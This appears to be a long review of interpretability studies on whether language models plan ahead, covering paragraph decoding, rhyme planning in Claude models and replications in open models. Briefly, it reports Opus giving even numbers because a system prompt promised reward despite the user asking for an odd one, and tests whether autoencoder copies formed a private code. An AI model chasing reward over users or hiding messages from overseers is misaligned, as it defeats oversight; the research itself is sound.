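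Regenerated paragraphs covered a related subject 99 per cent of the time and shared supporting facts 79 per cent of the time. Paragraphs generated from the blank prompt covered a related subject 4 per cent of the time.

### The fluent decoder

In one example, Llama's original paragraph was about a poetry conference in Toronto in May 2015 with more than 200 participants. The SONAR decoder produced a paragraph about an international poetry conference in Cologne in 2019, on its 35th anniversary. The continuation from transplanted states was a generic conference report with blanks for the year, the place and the field.

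The decoder could have written the Cologne paragraph, which looks like a blurred view of a plan, even if the hidden state contained no plan. If the hidden state at the break encoded only that the text is about a poetry conference and that an introduction comes next, a decoder that has learned to write fluent paragraphs would still add a city, a year and an anniversary, because such paragraphs usually have them. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complex probe may infer a plan that isn't there.

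When subject and details were scored separately, the SONAR decoder beat the ten-token baseline by 25 percentage points on subject but fell 14 points below the five-token baseline on details with supporting facts. A decoder that mostly fills in a known topic would produce this result. The linear map may also have lost details that Llama had represented, since a map that can't distinguish Toronto from Cologne may produce a blend of both. The transplanted states preserved more details, at 15 per cent, so some specific information does seem to be present at the break.

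The transplant has a similar problem, because Llama is also a fluent decoder. One original paragraph opened with the stock phrase "In conclusion, the concept of" and called meritocracy a promise and a paradox. The continuation opened with the same phrase but discussed nothingness. The transplanted states had apparently carried over how the paragraph would start and what kind of paragraph it was, but not its subject. A shared opening can also raise the similarity score, since embedding models tend to give too much weight to the first few tokens.

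None of the cheat baselines can show how much the topic alone gives away, because they see nothing of the earlier text. A fairer opponent would be the same linear map trained on an embedding of the preceding paragraphs, which would be a text-only predictor like the ones Jung and colleagues used. Researchers could also compare each decoded paragraph with other paragraphs from the same text:

specific match = similarity to the next paragraph − average similarity to the text's other paragraphs.

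If the decoder had recovered only the topic, this difference would be close to zero. It could still be positive if the decoder had detected only that a conclusion was due, so the comparison should use paragraphs at similar places in the text where possible.

### When the information appears

To find out when the next paragraph becomes decodable, Pochinkov and colleagues tested Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 20 pairs of paragraphs about different topics, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture. They transplanted hidden states from tokens up to ten positions before and after the break. The continuations' average similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They conclude that Gemma mostly forms its plan for a paragraph when it reaches the break.

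With this method, that result is likely even if Gemma had already represented the second topic. In the middle of a sentence about blockchain, the model's immediate task is to finish the sentence, so the next 128 tokens of an isolated run from that state will naturally be about blockchain. A probe trained to detect the coming topic at each position would better test whether the second topic is absent.

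To learn more about what the break does, the researchers replaced an earlier token with a paragraph break and decoded from there. When they inserted the break five tokens before the real one, the decoded text's similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45, far higher than the usual 0.12 before a break. Gemma can evidently turn to the next topic as soon as a break appears, which suggests that it looks up the topic when needed. But the effect varied a lot from token to token, and the researchers found that a break doesn't generally trigger a plan.

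They also tested which layers most affect the next paragraph's topic. They used two prompts that both asked for a paragraph on cleaning a house, followed by one on either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. At the break between the paragraphs, they combined the early layers' hidden states from one prompt with the later layers' hidden states from the other, and repeated this with the split at progressively higher layers. The choice of topic depended mostly on layers 25 to 35 of 42. The exact range is uncertain because the test used a single pair of topics and the best match among many samples.

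Predicting a complete text worked less well. The researchers had a larger model write an outline of each finished text, and trained a linear map to predict the outline's SONAR numbers from Llama's activity at the newline after the prompt. The decoded outlines matched the original outlines' subjects at least moderately in 54 per cent of cases, and shared even minimal details in only 24 per cent. For an article about *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species about a metre tall, the decoded outline began with the discovery of small dinosaurs. The prompts already contained a title and a list of topics, so the subjects could match even if Llama had planned nothing.

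Pochinkov considers the evidence for explicit planning in this small Llama weak and the evidence for implicit steering relatively strong. Explicit planning means that the model internally represents where the text should end up and would return to that course after a disturbance. With implicit steering, the model follows well-learned patterns from one state to the next, so its texts tend to go in certain directions, but a disturbance can send them elsewhere. The decoding results fit that judgement, although none of these experiments disturbed a text to see whether it returned to its course. A transplant into a blank prompt shows that Llama *can* write from the state at the break, but in the original run it also has access to the prompt and every earlier paragraph, and it may rely on those instead.

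### Compressing hidden states into codes

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly a model's activity over the prefix is related to its activity at later tokens, without using labels or decoded text. A strong relation many tokens later would suggest a long planning horizon.

Hidden states are too large to compare directly, so the researchers first compress them. An encoder network turns all the hidden states over the prefix, except those of the last layer, into a short list of numbers. It replaces that list with the nearest of 256 stored lists, whose index is the *code*. A decoder network must reconstruct the original hidden states from the code, so prefixes with similar hidden states tend to get the same code. In one task, this reduced an average of 591,360 numbers to a single code. At each later token, a second network assigns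 one of 64 codes to the last-layer hidden state, which determines what the model writes next.

The researchers then count how often each prefix code a occurs with each later code b and calculate the *mutual information*,

I = Σ p(a, b) · log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ],

over all pairs of codes. Suppose there were only two prefix codes and two later codes, all equally common. If each prefix code always came with the same later code, I would be 1 bit. If the pairing held 90 per cent of the time, I would be 0.53 bits, and if the codes were unrelated, it would be 0. To get the horizon, the researchers calculate I for each later token and divide by the largest value, so the results show how the relation changes with distance but not how strong it is overall.

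In tests on artificial data with known mutual information, the codes ranked the strong and weak relations correctly. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues prefer this method to probes because a probe's error depends on how much the target varies. For example, a probe can predict a constant perfectly even though the hidden state reveals nothing about it. Comparing the probe with a constant guess, as Merzouk and colleagues did for solution length, also accounts for that case.

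### Two tasks, two horizons

The researchers trained models with the GPT-3 Small architecture on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model learned meaningless strings of symbols from an invented grammar. The mutual information was highest for the next token and fell to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later. A model with more than 0.3 billion parameters showed the same rapid decline.

In the second task, the prompt listed the links of a small network in random order, and the model had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. The path had two intermediate nodes in the short version and four in the long one. In the short version, the prefix carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. The mutual information stayed high along the whole path in the long version. The researchers conclude that the horizon depends on the task, and suggest that the model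 may work backwards from the goal.

The design of the networks offers a simpler explanation for the short version. Only two nodes are linked to the goal, one on each correct path, so the model can find candidates for the second intermediate node by looking for links that contain a 2. The first intermediate node is harder to find because the start is also linked to decoy paths that never reach the goal. Looking up the goal's neighbours is useful preparation, but it is much simpler than working out a route.

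As with the probes, much of this information may come from the text itself. A code with unlimited detail would be enough to predict the whole greedy continuation in both tasks, so the measured horizon depends on which information remains after compression to 256 codes. Applying the same compression to the input tokens, before the first layer, would help separate what the model has computed from what the prompt contains.

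Every network had two correct paths, so the researchers could test whether the model also represents the one it doesn't write. They took the mutual information between the prefix and the unused correct path and divided it by the mutual information between the prefix and a decoy path. A ratio above 1 means the prefix codes contain more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy.

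| Task and training | Ratio | Correct paths written |
|---|---|---|
| Short, next-token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short, multi-token | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long, next-token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long, multi-token | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the models encode something about the correct path they leave unused. The goal's neighbours could again explain part of this. A model that marked both neighbours would mark half of the unused path's intermediate nodes in the short version and a quarter in the long version, but none of the decoy's. That would fit the lower ratios for long paths, although the researchers also calculated those ratios differently. Multi-token training, which Nagarajan and colleagues found helpful on their toy tasks, made no consistent difference to horizons or ratios.

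Neither task is much like creative writing. The grammar has local rules, as sentences do, but no subject matter. The path task gives the model the endpoint and asks it to fill in the middle, whereas someone writing a detective story also has to choose the culprit. The researchers also used ordinary web text, but only to test which earlier hidden states are most closely related to the next-token decision. The most recent 16 tokens ranked highest, and most of their contribution came from the last one. The researchers did not measure a horizon or look for unused continuations in that text.

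Researchers could apply the second idea to stories by resampling a detective story from page three and collecting the different endings. If the doctor is guilty in the original run and the niece is guilty in many of the others, the hidden states on page three should contain more information about the niece than about a suspect who is almost never guilty. The baseline would again be a text-only predictor given the same pages.

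## Finding and replacing a planned rhyme in Claude models

The paragraph decoders had no exact target, so it was hard to say how much of a planned paragraph they had recovered. Rhyming couplets allow a more precise test because researchers know the rhyme word will come at the end of the second line and can check by its sound whether it fits. Many different lines can also lead up to the same word, so researchers can replace the rhyme in the hidden states and see whether the model changes the words before it.

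Good rhymes alone are weak evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues note that even earlier poetry programs, built with relatively simple tools, were fairly successful. They credit Anthropic with the first study of implicit planning in poetry. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024.

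The researchers asked Claude for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". With greedy decoding, Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that important parts of the computation took place at the newline token between the two lines, before Claude had written any of the second line. They had expected improvisation, in which features for the rhyming sound and the subject would combine at the end of the second line to make "rabbit" the most probable word.

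### Tracing "rabbit" back to the newline

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because they usually take part in many unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network that imitates the part of each layer that computes on one token position at a time. It has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and later ones. Researchers label a feature by looking at texts in which it is active.

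The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms to make up the difference. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model. They can then calculate how much each feature contributes to other features and to the output. An *attribution graph* is a map of these contributions. To draw one, the researchers start from an output word, trace the contributions backwards, remove those with little influence, and group related features by hand.

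The graph for "rabbit" had the following main steps:

1. At "it", the end of the first line, features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" and "et" were active.
2. These activated features for possible rhyme words, including "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline.
3. The "rabbit" features at the newline contributed to features at the last position before the rhyme, which made Claude more likely to write "rabbit".

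Other features promoted parts of possible rhymes, such as the "ab" sound that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

Lindsey and colleagues copied the attention patterns without analysing them, so the graph does not show why the end of the second line draws on the newline in particular. The error terms are also uninterpreted. The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in Claude itself.

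### Changing the word at the newline

The researchers suppress a feature by setting its activity to a negative multiple of its original value, and inject one by switching on a feature they found in another text. They labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects.

The researchers first suppressed or injected rhyme sounds and candidate words at the newline, and found strong effects on the probability of the last word. They let Claude write the line again only in a later experiment, so the words in between apparently stayed the same in this one. If so, the objection about the niece in the detective story doesn't apply, because the change at the newline can't affect the last word by changing the text before it.

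The researchers then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green", a feature from a separate poem, at one token at a time. This changed the final word only when they did it at the newline, so they call the newline the planning site. If the feature simply made Claude more likely to write "green" soon afterwards, injecting it near the end of the line should have worked at least as well. Jung and colleagues applied their push towards Social events at every token, so they couldn't compare positions in this way. But the test on Claude covered one couplet and one replacement word, so it doesn't show that Claude always stores a rhyme at the newline.

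Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph, for the word "like", to see whether the planned rhyme also affected the words leading up to it. The same "rabbit" features at the newline contributed to "like" by activating features for comparisons, which typically precede phrases such as "like a". A comparison is a natural way to get from hunger to a rabbit, but a line about hunger can end in "habit" without one. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude changed the wording to suit "habit". This is the backward planning that Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires. However, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a similarly strict definition and reports that even large models seldom plan far ahead in couplets.

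The researchers also let Claude rewrite the whole second line, taking 500 samples for each intervention. Claude changed the sentence structure to reach the new word. The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". It wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" with "green" injected and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" with "rabbit" injected.

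The 70 per cent figure is probably out of 50 injections, two per poem, since 70 per cent of 25 is not a whole number. The standard error would then be about 6 percentage points. The test hardly needs a baseline, because a line about moonlight would almost never end in "rabbit" without the injection.

But neither new line rhymes with "light". The injection was strong enough to override the rhyme, so it shows that the hidden state at the newline can determine how a line ends, but it doesn't show how Claude chooses a word that rhymes. In one of the published successes, injecting "rabbit" after a first line about falling rain produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which doesn't end in the injected word. Either the researchers scored some cases generously, or the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

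### How often Claude had a plan to replace

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word, or that Claude may not always plan. The 70 per cent success rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because injecting "rabbit" gives Claude a word to end the line on whether or not it had already planned one. The rate measures how readily Claude follows a plan the researchers supply.

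In describing the poem experiments, the researchers don't report how strong the injections were. In another experiment in the same paper, they needed about four times a feature's usual activity to make Claude give a synonym instead of an antonym, and they used six times. If the rhyme injections were similarly strong, they may be better evidence of what Claude can do under an unusually strong intervention than of how it normally writes. Without the strengths, other researchers can't judge this or repeat the experiment exactly.

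The choice of examples also limits how far the result extends. Attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are ones that worked. The researchers call these cases existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts, with no claim about how common it is. The evidence for the carrot couplet is strong because it combines a fixed line, a sweep over positions and a change in the words before the rhyme.

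### Describing a hidden state in words

A transcoder can identify a planned word only if it has a feature for that word. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes hidden states in free text instead of with a fixed set of features. The method trains two copies of the model under study. The first, the *verbalizer*, receives a single hidden state in place of a token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the hidden state. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

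If h is the original hidden state, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, training tries to reduce

error = average of ‖h − R(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns directly from this error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The researchers report the result as

variance explained = 1 − error / average of ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

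An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Opus the beginning of a text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point to predict what comes next. The verbalizer therefore learned from summaries full of expectations about the coming text, which could make its descriptions sound more like plans than they should. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

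Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on the carrot couplet with a newer and larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the hidden state at the newline repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and gave "habit" as another possible ending. They took this to suggest that Opus represents a plan to end the couplet with "rabbit".

The description also wrongly called "rabbit" the final token before the newline, although the first line ends in "grab it", and it quoted several lines of verse that were not in the prompt. The hidden state probably has something to do with rabbits, since the description mentions them repeatedly, but the description is not a reliable guide to what role they play.

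The verbalizer could have added the rabbit itself, like the decoder that invented a poetry conference in Cologne. The hidden state might have encoded only a carrot, a joke and the sound of "grab it". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could in principle infer more than a hidden state encodes.

### From rabbit to mouse

To find out whether the description had anything to do with what Opus writes, the researchers edited it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited description into hidden states, and the difference between them, Δ, gave a direction for steering. They added it at the newline only:

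h → h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the length of the push relative to the hidden state. From α = 0.5, a push half as long as the hidden state itself, Opus no longer ended the line with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers. One steered line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

Steering succeeded about half the time. Some lines were garbled, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that steering may sometimes fail because the plan matters most at another layer, is spread over several tokens, or is missing from the reconstruction.

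Besides changing the rhyme, the edit replaced carrots with cheese, which changed the poem's subject. Opus might write "mouse" in a poem about cheese without having planned the ending. Editing only the carrots, and then only the rhyme words, would separate the two effects. The researchers also note that the push may simply have made Opus more likely to write "mouse" because the word appears in the edited description.

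An experiment without poetry tested that possibility better. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt (the instructions that precede the conversation) said that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and steered Opus with the difference between the two versions. Opus then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random direction. The edit didn't name an odd number, so it can't have worked by promoting a word it contained. This makes it more plausible that edited descriptions can change what a model represents, but it doesn't show that the mouse edit worked the same way.

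A stricter test replaces the entire hidden state with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, it consistently produced "mouse" when the researchers applied it at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planned rhyme. Two quite different methods therefore changed the rhyme at the same place in the same model, which supports the original finding more strongly than the description from Opus does.

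### How often the descriptions are invented

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often the verbalizer's descriptions made things up, using ordinary texts so they could compare each description with what the model had read. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the claims in each description and judged whether the text supported them. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. For example, the verbalizer correctly identified the subject of a text on Korean historical records but named a source that the text did not mention. False claims were common, and further training did not make them less common.

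The researchers found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so the repeated mentions of a rabbit deserve more trust than the invented lines of verse. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

They also considered whether the two copies had developed a private code, with information in the wording that a human reader could not see. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly. These changes would probably have broken such a code, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text. The descriptions also generally agreed with features from a sparse autoencoder, another kind of trained dictionary, but the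 comparison is loose because the descriptions are often more specific than the features.

None of these checks can confirm a claim about a plan. The researchers could look up whether a text mentioned a Korean king, but they had no such record of what Opus planned to write. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the related point that descriptions that seem absurd are unlikely to describe the model's computation correctly, though they might. Most of the evidence for a planned rhyme therefore has to come from the intervention.

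### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a third method, the *Jacobian lens*, which requires neither a dictionary nor a second model. It lists the words that a hidden state tends to make a model write, either immediately or later on. These can include a rhyme that the model has planned but not yet written.

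Suppose researchers slightly change a hidden state in the middle of the model. This changes the hidden states at the end of the model, both at the same position and at later ones. For very small changes the relation is linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it. The researchers average this matrix over many positions in a thousand texts of 128 tokens each. In the notation used for hidden states earlier,

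J(k) = average of ∂h(j, last) / ∂h(i, k), over positions j ≥ i.

To read a hidden state at layer k, they multiply it by J(k) and apply the model's own final step:

word scores = softmax( U · norm( J(k) · h(i, k) ) ),

where norm rescales the result and U is the matrix that the model uses to turn its last hidden state into a score for every token. The averaging matters because a hidden state can affect a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. The average keeps what generally makes the model write the word.

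The lens also assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in the hidden states, which makes it possible to exchange one word for another. Let V contain the directions for "fight" and "light", and let V⁺ be its pseudoinverse, which calculates how much of each direction a hidden state contains. The researchers compute

c = V⁺h, h → h + V(c′ − c),

where c′ is c with its two numbers exchanged. If a hidden state contains 5 units of "fight" and 1 of "light", it afterwards contains 1 of "fight" and 5 of "light". Everything outside these two directions stays the same. The size of the change therefore comes from the model's own activity, whereas in ordinary steering the researcher has to choose it.

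### Swapping "fight" for "light"

The researchers gave the model the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". They then swapped "fight" and "light". The next word changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended with "morning light".

This example improves on the earlier injections in one respect, because "light" still rhymes with "night". The model also changed the word before the rhyme to suit the new ending, which is evidence of backward planning, though only one word back.

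However, the researchers made the swap at every token position, including the one where the model chose between "coming" and "morning", so the result doesn't show that the model relied on a plan stored at the start of the line. Strengthening the representation of "light" in the hidden state may also favour "morning" because the two words often occur together, and "light" may then follow because it fits. Making the swap only at the newline would show whether the earlier representation is enough to produce the result.

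Gurnee and colleagues give success rates for a different task, answering 50 factual questions with an unstated intermediate step. One question asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps succeeded in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These figures suggest that the directions are useful for changing a model's reasoning, but they don't measure how often swaps succeed on couplets.

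### Further tests on verse

The researchers also compared the Jacobian lens with two older methods on several sets of prompts, including one of poetry. For each prompt, they checked how high each method ranked the word the model should have been working out. On the poems, they read the hidden state at the newline. The Jacobian lens did substantially better than the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final step directly to an earlier hidden state. The *tuned lens*, which learns to predict the model's next token, recovered almost nothing, understandably, because the token after a newline gives little information about a rhyme several words away. The comparison extends the readout to poems beyond the soldier couplet, but it doesn't show that swapping the planned rhyme changes the line in those poems.

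In a broader experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to write next. Its scores on multiple-choice questions and on recognising sentiment barely changed, but it became much worse at writing sonnets than the smaller, unmodified Haiku 4.5. In a separate test, removing directions over a narrower range of layers made stories only slightly worse.

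The damage to sonnets fits the idea that a model has to represent words internally while it writes verse. But the removal affected every concept the lens found, including the poem's subject and the instructions for its form, and losing any of these could make a poem worse. Removing only the coming rhyme words would test planning more directly.

In its standard form, the lens can only list words that are a single token, so it may miss a rhyme that the model writes as several tokens. Some of its lists make no sense to a human reader, and they don't show how the words on them relate to one another. For example, "rabbit" and "habit" might both appear at a newline without any sign that they are alternatives for the same place.

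### One company and one famous couplet

The three methods have different weaknesses. A transcoder may lack the right feature, a verbalizer may mention a rabbit that the model isn't representing, and the lens is limited to single tokens. An error in one method is therefore unlikely to explain why all three found an upcoming rhyme at the line break. The methods also worked on different generations of Claude, so the result is probably not peculiar to one model.

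But the three studies are not independent. Anthropic ran them all on its own models, and at least four researchers, Emmanuel Ameisen, Joshua Batson, Jack Lindsey and Adam Pearce, co-wrote all three papers. Outsiders can't inspect Claude's hidden states, so they can't check how the researchers chose the poems or whether other couplets failed. Anthropic has released both code for the Jacobian lens and trained autoencoders for some open models, so others can apply these tools to other models. Other researchers, including Maar and colleagues, have already tested for planned rhymes in open models with their own methods.

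Reusing the carrot couplet creates another problem. Anthropic published it in March 2025, before Opus 4.6 came out, so the training data for Opus may have included the couplet and discussions of it. The original ending that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report for Opus matches Claude 3.5 Haiku's word for word. Opus may have remembered the line, in which case "rabbit" at the newline would suggest that it was recalling a rhyme, not composing one. This doesn't affect the Haiku results, because Haiku came out before the paper. For newer models, researchers would need unpublished couplets.

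## Repeating the rhyme test in open models

Lindsey and colleagues found information about a coming rhyme in Claude at the newline. Three studies from 2026 looked for the same thing in open models. In January, Maar and colleagues reported implicit planning in all 23 models they tested. In May, Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, found that only one of 14 models relies on the newline. In September, Jacopin, in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no sign of a plan at the newline in four small models.

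These results conflict less than they seem to. A model can get the rhyme from the newline or from the last word of the first line, which every later token can attend to. The three studies differ mainly in which of these two positions they count.

### Steering between rhyme families

Maar and colleagues worked with ten *rhyme families*, which are sets of words that all rhyme, such as "night", "light" and "bright". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family. The researchers used 85 of them to build steering directions and kept 20 for testing. To steer from the "-ee" family towards "-ight", they calculated

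s = 1.5 · (average h over "-ight" lines − average h over "-ee" lines),

where h is the hidden state at one layer and one position, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. They tried adding s at every layer and both positions, kept the combination that worked best for each pair of families, and sampled 50 couplets for each test line.

The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Nearly all were tested both with and without fine-tuning to follow instructions.

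The researchers measured forward planning by counting how often the second line ended in a word from the target family. In most models, steering produced such a word about as often as the unsteered model rhymed with its own first line. Steering did clearly worse only in two base models that were poor at rhyming anyway, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues used a *regeneration* test. They took a second line, deleted its last word and the first line, and had the model supply the last word again. For example, the model might have to complete "And stood for years, enduring every" without seeing the first line, which ended in "brick". If it still produces a rhyme for "brick", such as "trick", more often than chance, the remaining words of the second line must make that rhyme more likely. They estimated chance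 from how often the regenerated word belonged to one of the other families.

All 23 models beat chance on this test. Steered lines led back to the target rhyme family about as often as unsteered lines led back to their own, so steering had changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. For example, after a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

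The researchers also compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering at every token of the second line. They counted the tokens where the most probable word changed, and those where the probabilities differed by more than a fixed threshold. Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally showed more of these changes. In a separate task, steering a model's answer from "eye" to "heart" also made it more likely to write "a" instead of "an" before the noun, and similar effects appeared in all 23 models.

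### What the steering results establish

Steering at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of forward planning. If steering makes the hidden state at "tree" resemble the one at "night", the model may continue as if the first line had ended in "night". That would show only that the second line depends on the word it has to rhyme with, which was not in dispute. The regeneration test is more informative, because if the rhyme had no influence until the last word, we would not expect the earlier words of the second line to make a word with that rhyme more likely.

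The words in between could still favour a rhyme because of their subject. Lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, so the steering direction may encode darkness as well as the sound, and a line about darkness can easily end in "light". Maar and colleagues reduced this risk for some rhyme families by replacing training lines that used the same few words with a balanced set of five lines for each of 17 words. A more direct test would build two directions from lines that share a subject but have different rhymes.

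The results also concern families of words, whereas the Claude experiments concerned particular words such as "rabbit". Maar and colleagues tried to steer towards a single word in one further experiment. They built a direction from first lines that strongly suggested "night" or "light", and added it at the newline of a new couplet that could end in either. This shifted the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and at most 50 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Since "night" and "light" rhyme, a representation of the sound alone could not have caused the shift, but a representation of the subject could have, because the first lines were written to suggest one word or the other.

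Jacopin objected that the steering directions differ greatly in length between models, from 4.0 in a small Llama to 116.1 in a small Gemma, so the same multiplier of 1.5 pushes some models much harder than others. This objection seems weak because the length reflects how far apart the two rhyme families lie in each model, so the push is the same size relative to that distance. When he tried to repeat the experiment, steering made Llama rhyme less often and Gemma more often, but he used one fixed layer about four-fifths of the way through each model. Maar and colleagues had searched all layers and found that steering at the last word usually works best in the earlier ones.

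### Which position the model uses

All 23 models responded to steering at the last word. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In both models, it worked in the middle layers and was slightly less effective than steering at the last word. Both also showed the effect before instruction tuning.

A feature in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fits this pattern. It responds to words that rhyme with "night" and to the newline after a first line ending in such a word, but not to the newline after the second line, when no further rhyme is needed. A similar feature in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model responds to the words but not to the newline.

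Maar and colleagues then looked for the parts of Gemma 2 that carry the rhyme forward. Attention in each layer consists of several *heads*, each of which selects earlier positions and the information to copy from them. Two heads were particularly important. In four couplets, they left the model unsteered but replaced these two heads' outputs with the outputs they would have had under steering. This reproduced between 59 and 93 per cent of the steering effect on the choice between the two continuations. For example, after "And stood for years, enduring", the model became more likely to write "sun and rain" than "every trick".

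The two heads attend to both the last word and the newline throughout the second line, but they mostly influence the next token near the end of that line. Four couplets are too few to show how general this is, and the researchers had picked places where steering made a large difference.

In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the researchers blocked attention to the last word, the newline, or both. With both blocked, the model could no longer rhyme well. With only one blocked, it still rhymed and wrote lines that led up to the rhyme, although it did best on the regeneration test when both were available. The newline is therefore useful to this model but not essential.

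### Probes at the newline

Maar and colleagues found where steering works, but a position might contain information about the rhyme even if steering there has no effect. Ma and Rui therefore used probes as well as patching. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

They first tested whether hidden states routinely encode words far ahead in ordinary text. They had each model continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, using greedy decoding, and trained linear probes to predict the token k places ahead. The baseline was a predictor based only on how common each word was. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at k = 8 the probes did no better than the baseline in any layer of the three models shown.

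The researchers then trained probes on 1,200 couplets whose first lines Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written. The rhyme came eight tokens after the newline on average, and the couplet probes did far better than the comparable probes on ordinary text, those for k = 8. Probes at the last word and the newline also did much better than probes at later tokens, even though later tokens are closer to the rhyme.

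This advantage increased with model size. In Gemma 3, the largest difference in accuracy between the newline and the next token grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, models of up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear difference, but the largest model in each family showed one.

The control on ordinary text shows that a word eight tokens ahead generally can't be predicted from hidden states, but this doesn't establish that the couplet probes found a plan. Almost any word might come eight tokens later in an ordinary passage, whereas a line that has to rhyme with "fright" can end with only one of a few dozen words. A text-only predictor given just the last word of the first line would therefore also beat the ordinary-text result, and Ma and Rui did not include one. They acknowledge that the newline may have gathered information by attending to the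 rhyme word, without the model using that information later.

### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui applied activation patching. They wrote five pairs of prompts, with the two prompts in each pair differing only in the last word of the first line. In one pair, a woman felt a sudden sense of "fright" in one prompt and "fear" in the other. Each prompt also supplied the first three words of the second line, here "and hoped that". They ran the "fright" prompt with one hidden state replaced by its counterpart from the "fear" prompt, and counted how often the completed line rhymed with "fear". They sampled 20 completions per pair, so each rate is based on 100 lines.

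In Gemma-3-27B, the version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, the result depended on the layer. Patching the last word redirected the rhyme in the lower layers, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62. Patching the newline became effective at about the same layer, and at layer 33 it redirected 63 per cent of lines. Ma and Rui call this change of position a *handoff*. It probably works as follows:

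1. In the lower layers, the hidden state at "fright" carries the sound to rhyme with.
2. Around layers 28 to 30, attention heads at the newline copy information about that sound from "fright".
3. In higher layers, the tokens of the second line get the sound mainly from the newline.

This explains why the two kinds of patch succeed at different depths. If the researchers change "fright" to "fear" at layer 10, the heads copy the new sound to the newline. If they change it at layer 40, the change comes too late because the newline already contains the old sound.

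In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, probes could decode the rhyme at the newline, but patching the newline had almost no effect on the rhyme at any layer. Patching the last word worked well at every layer.

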